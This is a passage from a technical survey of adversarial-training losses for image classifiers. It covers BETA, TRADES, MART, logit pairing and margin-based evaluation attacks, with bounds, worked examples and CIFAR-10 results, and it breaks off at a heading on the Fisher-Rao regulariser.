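The defender still minimises cross-entropy while the attacker maximises a margin, so one side's gain is no longer the other's loss, and the game is not zero-sum. The order of the two maxima doesn't matter, so the attack can search for each wrong class separately. The Best Targeted Attack (BETA) does this:

1. For each wrong class j, draw a random starting perturbation δ_j.
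2. Take T gradient steps that raise M_j(x + δ_j), using a standard optimiser such as RMSprop, and project back into the ball and the valid pixel range after each step.
3. Return the δ_j with the highest final margin M_j.

BETA adversarial training (BETA-AT) computes the cross-entropy at the returned point and updates the weights as usual.

In the linear example, BETA runs one search towards the second class and another towards the third. They end at mirror-image points with the same margin, 0.13, and both points are adversarial examples.

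### Which guarantees survive

Robey and colleagues write that the usual relaxation "voids all guarantees" on robustness. That is too strong. However many classes there are, the true class has a probability of at most one half at a misclassified point, so the loss there is at least ln 2. If the exact maximum of cross-entropy over a ball is below ln 2, the ball contains no adversarial example. Averaging over the data gives

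R_rob ≤ E[ loss at BETA's exact solution ] / ln 2 ≤ E[ maximum loss over the ball ] / ln 2.

The inequality on the left holds because BETA's exact solution is a misclassified point whenever one exists. Both training objectives are therefore upper bounds on robust error, so driving either one to zero also drives robust error to zero. BETA's bound is at least as tight as the usual one. If a ball's worst cases are the two points from the opening example, the ball contributes 1 to the robust error, 1.15 to BETA's bound and 1.56 to the usual bound.

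The usual relaxation therefore loosens the bound and weakens the attack. With ten classes, a maximum loss between 0.69 and 2.30 doesn't determine whether the input is robust. The attack may also return a point the model classifies correctly when a misclassified one was available, and training then updates the weights on the wrong example. In practice neither bound is guaranteed, because both assume an exact maximum. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) notes that formal guarantees for adversarially trained networks take infeasibly long to compute, and changing the attack loss doesn't alter that.

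Even with a better attack, a classifier with a robust error close to 100% can have a lower worst-case loss than one with a robust error of zero, both for cross-entropy and for the margin losses. For example, suppose a ten-class classifier gives the true class 11% and each other class slightly less, everywhere in every ball. Its robust error is zero and its cross-entropy loss is 2.21. A classifier that gives the true class 49% and one rival 51% has a robust error of 100% but a loss of only 0.71. Le and colleagues proved that only the 0-1 loss, up to a positive factor and a constant for each label, can rank classifiers by robust error on every dataset.

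These are worst cases over all possible classifiers, but milder reversals occur among trained networks. Le and colleagues compared one CIFAR-10 network with eight others and found that one of the eight had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the first network. BETA-AT still uses cross-entropy for the defender, so it can misrank classifiers in the same way.

### BETA training on CIFAR-10

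Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks at ε = 8/255 and attacked each with FGSM, 10-step PGD, 40-step PGD, BETA and Auto-PGD. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the five attacks. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy under attack, and "last" is the one at the end of training.

| Training | Attack steps per image | Natural accuracy (best) | Lowest attacked accuracy (best) | Lowest attacked accuracy (last) |
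|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES | 10 | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| BETA-AT | 5 for each of 9 classes | 87.0% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| BETA-AT | 10 for each of 9 classes | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA-AT | 20 for each of 9 classes | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA-AT has less than a point more robust accuracy than PGD training and 1.7 points more natural accuracy. The robustness gap is larger at the end of training because PGD training shows robust overfitting, meaning that robust test accuracy falls as training continues after the first cut in the learning rate. BETA-AT hardly overfits in this way. The gap also depends on the attack. At the last checkpoint, it is 5.5 points under 40-step PGD but only 1.5 under Auto-PGD, which was the weaker attack on the PGD-trained network.

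Robey and colleagues infer that robust overfitting comes from using the wrong surrogate. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because BETA-AT changes the loss and also searches nine times as much per image. PGD training with nine restarts would have been a fairer control. Two-class problems offer another test, because the margin and cross-entropy have the same maximisers there. If the wrong surrogate were the only cause of robust overfitting, PGD training should not show it on those problems. The experiments didn't test this, because they all used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

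The extra searches take much more computation. Ten-step PGD training takes 11 forward-backward passes per image and ten-step BETA-AT takes about 91. With ImageNet's thousand classes, ten-step BETA-AT would take nearly 10,000. Five-step BETA-AT takes fewer passes but still uses 45 attack steps to PGD's ten, and at the best checkpoint it is 2.2 points less robust than ten-step PGD training. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, acknowledges that BETA-AT computes a perturbation for every class and then discards all but one. A smoothed version keeps them all and gives more weight to those with higher margins.

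BETA is easier to justify for testing a network than for training one, because a test only has to run once. On nine leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a 30-step version came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack and ran about five times as fast. But a targeted version of Auto-PGD with the same number of steps and a single start matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine. Targeted Auto-PGD also uses a margin loss and was already part of AutoAttack, so the result supports margin losses in general more than BETA in particular.

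### Margin losses in evaluation attacks

Several attack losses are positive exactly when the network is wrong. The table shows four losses for the linear example, where z denotes scores and p denotes probabilities. The harmless point is (0, −0.2) and the adversarial example is (0.57, −0.43).

| Loss to maximise | Formula | Harmless point | Adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −ln p_y | 0.97 | 0.92 |
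| Margin | highest wrong z − z_y | −0.20 | 0.13 |
| Probability margin | highest wrong p − p_y | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | margin ÷ (highest z − third-highest z) | −1.00 | 0.12 |

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024), which introduced the probability margin, notes that the logit margin is the sum of two cross-entropy objectives. Since z_j − z_y = ln p_j − ln p_y, maximising the logit margin pushes the true class's probability down and one rival's up. Plain cross-entropy lacks the rival's term, so its value does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

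Cross-entropy is also sensitive to the scale of the scores. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant changes no prediction, but it pushes the true class's probability so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network whose large scores made PGD almost useless until they divided the scores by a constant. They designed the DLR loss so that shifting or rescaling the scores doesn't change it.

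Auto-PGD left 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness with an average accuracy of 54.0% when it maximised cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin and 48.5% with DLR. On individual networks, the margin did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Some of these networks had defences that hide gradients, so the averages don't show how much of cross-entropy's weaker performance comes from the overlap between classes and how much from vanishing gradients. The choice of loss made little difference for ℓ2 attacks.

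Le and colleagues compared attacks on three ResNet-18 networks, one for each dataset. Switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 57.6% on CIFAR-10, from 33.6% to 28.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 29.4% to 27.3% on ImageNet. The drop is larger on the two datasets with more classes, as expected from the overlap, but it doesn't grow steadily with the number of classes, and three networks are too few to establish a trend. An attack that minimises the margin came within half a percentage point of AutoAttack on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it took 2 minutes, while AutoAttack took 104.

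Even with the right loss, the search can get stuck. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, illustrate this with a linear classifier that has a one-dimensional input. One wrong class's score rises to the right but never reaches the true class's score, while another wrong class's score exceeds it at the left end of the interval. The margin uses the higher of the two wrong-class scores, so an attack that starts in the right half moves to the right end, where the input is still classified correctly, and stays there. Two random starts find the error 75% of the time. Their MultiTargeted attack, the forerunner of BETA, runs one search per wrong class and always finds it. They proved that, for a linear model and a convex perturbation set, one search per wrong class is enough to find the worst perturbation.

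Adversarial training tends to make deep networks nearly linear inside the ball. With equal numbers of gradient steps, MultiTargeted reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.05%, while the best conventional version of PGD reduced it to 44.51%. On a TRADES network, the figures were 53.07% and 53.70%. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which is far from linear inside the ball, conventional PGD was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, against 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues concluded that on such a network many restarts with a single loss are more effective than a separate search for each class.

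## TRADES: splitting robust error into natural error and boundary error

In PGD training and BETA, the attacker tries to make the network misclassify the input. In TRADES, the attacker ignores the label and looks for a point x′ in the ball where the network's prediction differs as much as possible from its prediction at x. The training loss is the ordinary loss on x plus a penalty for that difference. Zhang and colleagues derived this loss by splitting robust error into two parts and bounding each separately.

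### Boundary error

With two classes, a classifier can fail on an example in one of two ways. Either it already misclassifies x, or it classifies x correctly but misclassifies some other point in the ball. No example falls under both headings, so the probabilities add up:

R_rob(f) = R_nat(f) + R_bdy(f), where

R_bdy(f) = Pr[ y f(x) > 0, but some x′ in B(x, ε) has y f(x′) ≤ 0 ].

Zhang and colleagues call R_bdy the boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within the allowed perturbation distance of its decision boundary. It equals natural accuracy minus robust accuracy, so one can calculate it from published results. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, it was at least 41.5%.

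The two parts can conflict. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between −1 and +1 on successive intervals of width ε. With ε = 0.1, the label is −1 from 0 to 0.1, +1 from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on. Every input is within ε of an interval with the other label.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
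|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the labels exactly (the Bayes classifier) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answers +1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

No classifier has a robust error below 1/2 here. Each input x in a negative interval forms a pair with x + ε in the positive interval that follows. If f is positive at x + ε, the attacker can move x there and cause a mistake. If not, f misclassifies x + ε without any attack. At least one input in every pair therefore counts as an error.

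In this example, the true label changes inside every ball, which the usual image radii are meant to prevent. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on photographs given enough data, because humans are both accurate and robust if they cannot see the perturbations.

### Bounding the natural error: the ψ-transform

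For the natural error, Zhang and colleagues used a result from *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006). This result limits a classifier's avoidable error when its surrogate loss is close to the minimum.

Take a single input whose label is positive with probability η > 1/2. Predicting +1 is wrong with probability 1 − η and predicting −1 is wrong with probability η, so the worse prediction adds θ = 2η − 1 to the error. In terms of the surrogate, a score α has the conditional risk C_φ(η, α) = ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α), whose lowest value is C*_φ(η). Write C⁻_φ(η) for the lowest value when the score must be zero or have the wrong sign. The difference

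ψ̃(θ) = C⁻_φ(η) − C*_φ(η), with η = (1 + θ)/2,

is the least excess surrogate risk that a classifier can have at this input if its score has the wrong sign. A surrogate is calibrated if this difference is positive whenever η differs from 1/2.

For the exponential loss at η = 0.9, the best score gives a conditional risk of 2√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6. A score with the wrong sign has a risk of at least 1, the value at zero. An excess error of 0.8 therefore implies an excess surrogate risk of at least 0.4.

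To average over many inputs one needs a convex function, so Bartlett and colleagues defined the ψ-transform, ψ, as the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds ψ̃. They proved that for every measurable f and every distribution

ψ( R_nat(f) − R*_nat ) ≤ R_φ(f) − R*_φ.

Here R_φ(f) is the average of φ(y f(x)), and the stars mark the lowest values any measurable function can reach. The last column of the table gives the inequality's upper bound on excess natural error when the excess surrogate risk is 0.02.

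| Loss | ψ(θ) | ψ(0.8) | Excess error allowed at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Sigmoid | θ | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Logistic | ½(1 − θ)log₂(1 − θ) + ½(1 + θ)log₂(1 + θ) | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.40 | 0.20 |

### Bounding the boundary error

The true label enters the boundary error only through the condition that f classifies x correctly. Dropping that condition can only make the probability larger. What remains is the probability that f changes sign somewhere in the ball, which happens when f(x)f(x′) is negative for some x′. This product is a margin in which the network's own prediction at x takes the place of the label, so a surrogate loss can stand in for the 0-1 loss as usual:

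R_bdy(f) ≤ Pr[ f changes sign in B(x, ε) ] ≤ E[ max over x′ of φ( f(x)f(x′)/λ ) ].

Dividing by the positive number λ doesn't change the sign, so the bound holds for every λ. It tells us little when λ is large, because the argument of φ then approaches zero, where all four losses in the table equal 1, and a probability is never greater than 1 anyway.

Dropping the condition loosens the bound, because an input that f misclassifies close to its boundary is counted once in the natural error and again here. The last inequality also requires φ to be at least 1 at every negative margin. Zhang and colleagues' theorem assumes this only at zero, but it extends to negative margins for any nonincreasing loss.

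### The theorem

Adding the two bounds gives their main result. Suppose φ is calibrated and non-negative, with φ(0) ≥ 1. Then for every measurable f, every distribution and every λ > 0,

R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R*_φ ) + E[ max over x′ of φ( f(x)f(x′)/λ ) ].

Calibration here has its ordinary meaning, defined for a single input without an attacker, and the proof uses it only to bound the natural error. To bound the boundary error, φ only has to be an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. The instructions in Zhang and colleagues' code repository say to use a calibrated loss in the robustness term as well, which the proof does not require.

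The left side compares the robust error of f with the best possible natural error, not the best possible robust error. In the interval example, R*_nat is 0 and every classifier has a robust error of at least 1/2, so the bound can never fall below 1/2. With the hinge loss, it can come close to 1/2. For example, let f be 1 on the positive intervals and 0.1 on the negative ones, and set λ = 0.01. This classifier always predicts +1, so its robust error is 0.5. Its hinge loss is 0 on half of the inputs and 1.1 on the other half, and the robustness term is zero, so the bound is 0.55. A constant score of 1 gives the same predictions, but its bound is 1.

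If some classifier minimises both natural error and boundary error, a bound near zero would guarantee nearly optimal robustness. Otherwise, the theorem does not establish whether the function that minimises the bound also minimises the robust error, as consistency would require.

Zhang and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound for losses that tend to zero as the margin grows. For any θ between 0 and 1, there are a distribution, a function f and a λ for which R_rob(f) − R*_nat equals θ and the inequality is arbitrarily close to an equality. Their construction, which follows Bartlett and colleagues' construction for natural error, puts all the data on two points and makes f negative everywhere. This f has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero, and a small enough λ makes the robustness term negligible. The lower bound therefore shows only that the natural-error part is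 tight, not how loose the bound on the boundary error is.

Zhang and colleagues tested the whole bound on MNIST by training networks to tell the digits 1 and 3 apart, with the hinge loss and ε = 0.1. Across four values of λ, the robust error under a 20-step attack was between 0.57% and 0.66%, and the bound exceeded it by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. They describe the bound as tight. The gap is small in absolute terms, but the bound is about twice the error, and the task is so easy that ordinary training produced no test errors.

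### From the theorem to a training loss

For two classes, TRADES minimises

E[ φ(y f(x)) + max over x′ of φ( f(x)f(x′)/λ ) ].

The constant R*_φ can be dropped because it has no effect on training. Zhang and colleagues also left out ψ⁻¹, for simplicity, and relied on tuning λ to compensate. Leaving it out changes nothing with the hinge loss, because ψ⁻¹ is the identity. With the logistic loss, ψ⁻¹(s) is roughly √(1.39s) when s is small. Lowering the excess surrogate risk from 0.08 to 0.02 lowers the theorem's bound by about 0.16 and the training loss by 0.06, while lowering it from 0.02 to 0 lowers the bound by another 0.17 but the training loss by only 0.02. No single λ can correct for this, because the ratio between the two reductions changes with the excess risk.

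The training loss can be justified more simply, without ψ or calibration. Its accuracy term is at least the natural error and its robustness term is at least the boundary error, so their sum is at least the robust error. The PGD objective is also an upper bound on the robust error, and neither bound is always tighter. For the earlier linear classifier, which has a margin of 1.5 at x, the hinge loss for PGD training is 0.40 at ε = 0.3 and 1.30 at ε = 0.6, while the TRADES loss with λ = 1 is 0.10 and 1.45.

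### The multi-class algorithm

With more than two classes, TRADES uses cross-entropy for accuracy and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for robustness. Write p(x) for the network's vector of class probabilities and β for 1/λ. The loss on one example is

−ln p_y(x) + β · max over x′ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ),

where KL( p ‖ q ) is the sum over classes of p_k ln(p_k/q_k). It is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise.

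The formula in the paper uses the cross-entropy between p(x) and p(x′) instead. This cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of p(x). The entropy does not depend on x′, so the attack would find the same points. The weight update would differ, because minimising the entropy also pushes the network to be more confident at x.

KL divergence is not symmetric, but Zhang and colleagues write that one may swap the two predictions. The code puts p(x) first. The same attack loop, with the same order, appears in *Different behavior of auto grad on PyTorch1.0 and >=1.1*, a question on the PyTorch forum, and in Torchattacks, a library of attacks.

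Training repeats these steps for each batch:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each image x to get a starting point x′.
2. Take K signed gradient steps that raise KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ), projecting back into the ball after each.
3. Update the weights on the sum of the two terms, with gradients passing through both p(x) and p(x′).

The noise is necessary because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at x′ = x, so the gradient there is zero and PGD would never leave x. A tiny displacement is enough, since PGD uses only the gradient's sign. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used a radius of 0.031 (about 7.9/255), ten steps of 0.007, batches of 128 images and 100 epochs. For MNIST at a radius of 0.3, they used 40 steps of 0.01.

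The robustness term does not involve the label, so it can also use unlabelled images.

### One image, worked through

Suppose the true class is the first of three, p(x) = (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), and the attack finds a point with p(x′) = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The accuracy term is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. The divergence is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.4) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.1) = 0.376 − 0.147 − 0.035 = 0.19.

At β = 6, the TRADES loss is 0.22 + 6 × 0.194 = 1.39. The PGD training loss at the same x′ would be −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The network still predicts the right class at x′, but most of the TRADES loss comes from the drop in its confidence. Swapping the arguments of the divergence would raise the TRADES loss to 1.58.

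An attack that maximises this divergence has the same weakness as one that maximises cross-entropy. If the ball also contains points with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.45, 0.5, 0.05), their divergences are 0.36 and 0.28. The attack selects the first point, which the network classifies correctly, over the second, which it misclassifies.

*THAT* (2021) raises a different objection, which is that on datasets with many classes, the classes with near-zero probability dominate the sum. In the direction that the code uses, each class is weighted by its probability at x, so these classes can dominate only if there are a great many of them or their probabilities change by a very large amount.

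The theorem doesn't cover this version of the loss. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the analysis covers only two classes, that training moves λ from inside the loss to outside it, and that the theorem allows all measurable functions, whereas training searches a limited class. They also proved that minimising the TRADES loss over linear classifiers can miss a linear classifier with zero robust error.

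Moving λ matters because a weight outside the loss can shrink the penalty below the error it is meant to bound. Any positive λ inside the loss gives a valid bound.

The elementary guarantee still holds, with a different constant. If the network gives the true class a probability p of at least one half at x, another class can overtake it at x′ only if the divergence is at least ln 2 − h(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At β = 6, the total loss on such an example is then at least −ln p + 6(ln 2 − h(p)), which has a minimum of about 0.62 near p = 0.57. If p is below one half, the accuracy term alone exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. Every robust error therefore adds at least about 0.62 to the summed loss, so an average loss of 0.05 would guarantee a robust error rate of at most about 8%, compared with 7% for PGD training. Both guarantees need an exact attack and are uninformative at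 the losses typical of CIFAR-10.

### The effect of β

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. The boundary error is the natural accuracy minus the robust accuracy.

| β | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 8.7% | 64.8% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 12.1% | 46.4% |
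| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 13.0% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 14.8% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 16.2% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 18.3% | 31.1% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 reduces boundary error by 22 points and increases natural error by 4. Raising β from 3 to 5 reduces boundary error by 3 points and increases natural error by 2, so robust accuracy rises by only one point. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increases robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowers natural accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to MNIST being easier.

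Evaluation with PGD may have overstated some of these accuracies. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that some TRADES runs produce gradient masking, which makes PGD attacks less effective, and that this happens more often when β is small.

### TRADES against PGD training

The main comparison used the wide residual network WRN-34-10. Zhang and colleagues reported that TRADES with β = 6 reached 84.92% natural accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.30% and 47.04% under the same attack. With β = 1, TRADES exceeded both of that network's accuracies, with 88.64% and 49.14%.

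The search for a bad x′ is essential to these results. Zhang and colleagues also tested an older method that penalises the difference between predictions on an image and on a copy with random noise added. It kept 94.64% natural accuracy, but a PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 0.15%.

Stronger attacks lowered the measured robust accuracy of TRADES. On the public leaderboard in Zhang and colleagues' repository, the β = 6 network has 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack and 52.92% under the best attack submitted. Its AutoAttack accuracy is still nine points higher than that of the network of Mądry and colleagues, which RobustBench lists at 44.04%.

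Much of that lead probably comes from training settings rather than the loss. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* found that the TRADES code stops training early, one epoch after a cut in the learning rate, and differs from a well-known implementation of PGD training in weight decay, the attack's starting point and the use of batch normalisation. Such differences could change robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about five points. RobustBench also lists a network from a study of overfitting in PGD training, with 85.34% natural accuracy and 53.42% under AutoAttack. Both figures are slightly better than those for TRADES, though the network is twice as wide. TRADES also had no advantage over PGD training at the best checkpoint in Robey and colleagues' ResNet-18 comparison.

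Tuning also helps TRADES. Awasthi and colleagues cite a version with averaged weights and a smoother activation function that reached 56.70% under AutoAttack, on a network of the same depth and width as the one that reached 53.42%. Because the two runs differ in several ways, comparing them does not show which loss is better.

### The 2018 competition

TRADES also placed first among nearly 2,000 submissions to the defence track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. Under the rules described in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), defences had to classify small photographs from 200 classes. An attack could submit up to 1,000 inputs per image and saw only the predicted label. For each image, the organisers took the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that any of the five best attacks had found, and a defence's score was the median of these distances.

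The winning entry, from Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University, combined the scores of three residual networks trained with TRADES. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom were on the team, report that it beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean perturbation distance. The runner-up also combined three networks, so ensembling alone does not explain the margin. But the two teams used different architectures and training examples, so it is hard to attribute the margin to the TRADES loss alone.

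The contest also used a weaker attacker than the usual white-box one. When Brendel and colleagues later attacked the three best defences with full access to their gradients, only a small part of their improvement over the baseline networks remained.

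## Other changes to the training loss

Most of the losses that researchers have proposed since PGD training and TRADES fit one template. For an image x with label y and a perturbed copy x′, the learner minimises

a·ℓ(x, y) + b·ℓ(x′, y) + β·w·D(x, x′),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, D measures how much the network's outputs at x and x′ differ, and w is a weight for the example. PGD training has a = 0, b = 1 and β = 0, and its attack maximises ℓ(x′, y). TRADES has a = 1, b = 0, w = 1 and D = KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ), and its attack maximises D. In their general algorithm for adversarial training, Zhao and colleagues also let the attack and the weight update use different losses and different labels.

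### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, set a = b = w = 1 and let D be the squared distance between the two score vectors (logits), ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖². Ordinary adversarial training gives x and x′ the same label but doesn't indicate that x′ resembles x more than it resembles any other image of that class. The pairing term adds this information. On ImageNet at a radius of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 3.9% for the same training without the term. Their attacks took at most ten steps and were targeted, meaning each was meant to produce one particular wrong class.

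The result did not hold under longer attacks. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the released ImageNet network and reduced its accuracy to 0.6% with targeted attacks and 0.1% with untargeted ones. The loss surface around an image was sometimes bumpier than an ordinary network's and lower close to the image, so PGD needed more steps but still succeeded. Kannan and colleagues replied that their figures came from other, unreleased networks.

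Engstrom and colleagues also criticised the objective for including the loss on clean images and for using a targeted attack in training. The clean loss can't fully explain the method's weakness, since TRADES also includes it and has held up much better.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own networks and tuned the attack's step size, number of steps and restarts. The table gives accuracy under their strongest attack on 1,000 test images. "Mixed" training uses half clean and half attacked images.

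| Dataset and radius | Mixed | Mixed + ALP | Attacked only | Attacked only + ALP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 7.3% | 10.5% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 16/255 | 9.4% | 13.5% | 16.3% | 16.5% |

Pairing adds two to four points to mixed training but gives no reliable gain when every training image is attacked. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether the gains in mixed training were real or came from a distorted loss surface. Two other methods from the original paper need less computation because they use no attack in training, but both failed outright. The first pairs the scores of random clean images, and its accuracy on MNIST fell from 62.4% under default PGD to 4.1% under 10,000 restarts with larger steps. The second penalises large scores, and its accuracy fell from 70.6% to 5.0% in the same test.

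### MART

MART, or misclassification-aware adversarial training, changes both the label term and the weight. It grew out of an experiment on CIFAR-10 by Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. A small PGD-trained network misclassified 13% of its training images, and they compared these with an equally large group that it classified correctly. Retraining without perturbing the misclassified group caused a steep drop in robust accuracy, while leaving the other group unperturbed had only a slight effect. Using the weaker FGSM attack on the misclassified images made almost no difference, but adding a KL term to their loss helped considerably. The MART loss is

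BCE(x′, y) + β·(1 − p_y(x))·KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ), where

BCE(x′, y) = −ln p_y(x′) − ln(1 − highest wrong-class probability at x′).

The attack still maximises ordinary cross-entropy. The second term of BCE (boosted cross-entropy) makes the loss depend on the most probable wrong class as well as the true one. The weight 1 − p_y(x) is a smooth substitute for a yes-or-no test of whether the network misclassifies x.

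For the image in the TRADES example, with p(x) = (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) and p(x′) = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the BCE is 0.69 + 0.51 = 1.20. The weight is 0.2, so at β = 6 the KL term adds only 0.23. If the network gave the true class 10% probability at x, the weight would be 0.9. The loss has no cross-entropy term at x, so the label affects p(x) directly only through the weight. This may help explain MART's low natural accuracy.

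With a WRN-34-10 network on CIFAR-10, Wang, Zou and colleagues reported 58.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 56.4% for TRADES and 52.7% for PGD training. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, later trained all three methods with the same settings, three times each. These are their averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training | Natural accuracy | Under 100-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
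|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.9% | 50.3% | 46.7% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 51.9% | 47.6% |
| MART | 77.9% | 52.8% | 46.7% |

MART is the best of the three under PGD but no better than PGD training under AutoAttack, and its natural accuracy is five points lower. It also loses its lead under AutoAttack on the larger WRN-28-10. MART's original comparison used PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which evidently overstated its advantage.

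### Replacing or splitting the KL term

The squared-error version of TRADES measures the difference between the two probability vectors by ‖p(x) − p(x′)‖² instead of the KL divergence. For the example image this is 0.3² + 0.25² + 0.05² = 0.155. The squared error never exceeds 2, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit. In *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization*, Yin and Ruan compared the two versions on CIFAR-10 with a million generated images added. Squared error raised accuracy under 40-step PGD from 58.5% to 59.7% on a PreActResNet-18 and from 63.2% to 63.8% on a WRN-28-10. But under AutoAttack, the PreActResNet-18 stayed at 54.6% and the WRN-28-10 fell from 59.4% to 58.9%.

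Another approach keeps the KL divergence but splits its gradient in two. Write z and z′ for the scores at x and x′. With respect to z′, the gradient of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) is p(x′) − p(x), the same as for cross-entropy with p(x) as a soft label. With respect to z, it equals the gradient of

¼ Σ_i Σ_j p_i(x) p_j(x) [ (z_i − z_j) − (z′_i − z′_j) ]²,

with the weights p_i(x) p_j(x) and z′ held fixed. This is a weighted squared error between score differences, so the divergence resembles logit pairing at x and soft-label training at x′.

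For the example image, the derivative of the KL term with respect to the true class's score is −0.30 at x′ and +0.22 at x. A descent step on this term therefore raises that score on the attacked image and lowers it on the clean one. The accuracy term raises the clean score at a rate of 0.2, while at β = 6 the KL term lowers it at a rate of 1.3. This is one way TRADES loses natural accuracy.

*Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* modifies the two parts of the divergence separately. It removes the asymmetry in the squared error, smooths its weights and adds information about whole classes to reduce the bias from individual images. The asymmetry matters most in knowledge distillation. There, one network learns from another whose outputs are fixed, so the squared-error part has no effect. TRADES already trains through both predictions, so the case for removing the asymmetry is weaker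 there. The paper reports a new best robustness on RobustBench, but entries there differ in more than the loss.

### Weighting examples by their distance from the boundary

Other methods multiply the loss on each attacked image by a weight, giving w(x)·ℓ(x′, y). GAIRAT, from *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, on the view that they are easier to attack. MAIL also gives these images more weight. MMA instead varies the perturbation radius from image to image.

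None of these methods has done well under AutoAttack. Wang, Ye and colleagues collected published results for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.7% for GAIRAT, 39.6% for MAIL and 37.2% for MMA, compared with 49.9% for PGD training with averaged weights. The settings differed between papers, and weight averaging helps, but a gap of ten points or more is hard to attribute to tuning alone.

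An experiment in the same paper suggests why emphasising the boundary helps so little. Its boundary images were those that the network classified correctly without an attack but misclassified under an attack with a tenth of the usual radius. Robust accuracy hardly changed when the perturbation on these images was reduced during training, but it fell sharply when the perturbation was reduced on the other correctly classified images. The second group is presumably much larger, which could explain part of the difference. MART's experiment avoided this problem by using groups of equal size.

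Another change is to replace the one-hot label with a softer target. ADR, a 2024 method that does this, has a reported accuracy of 26.4% under AutoAttack with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. PGD training reached 25.0% in runs by Wang, Ye and colleagues, but the two figures come from different training set-ups.

### The Fisher-Rao regulariser

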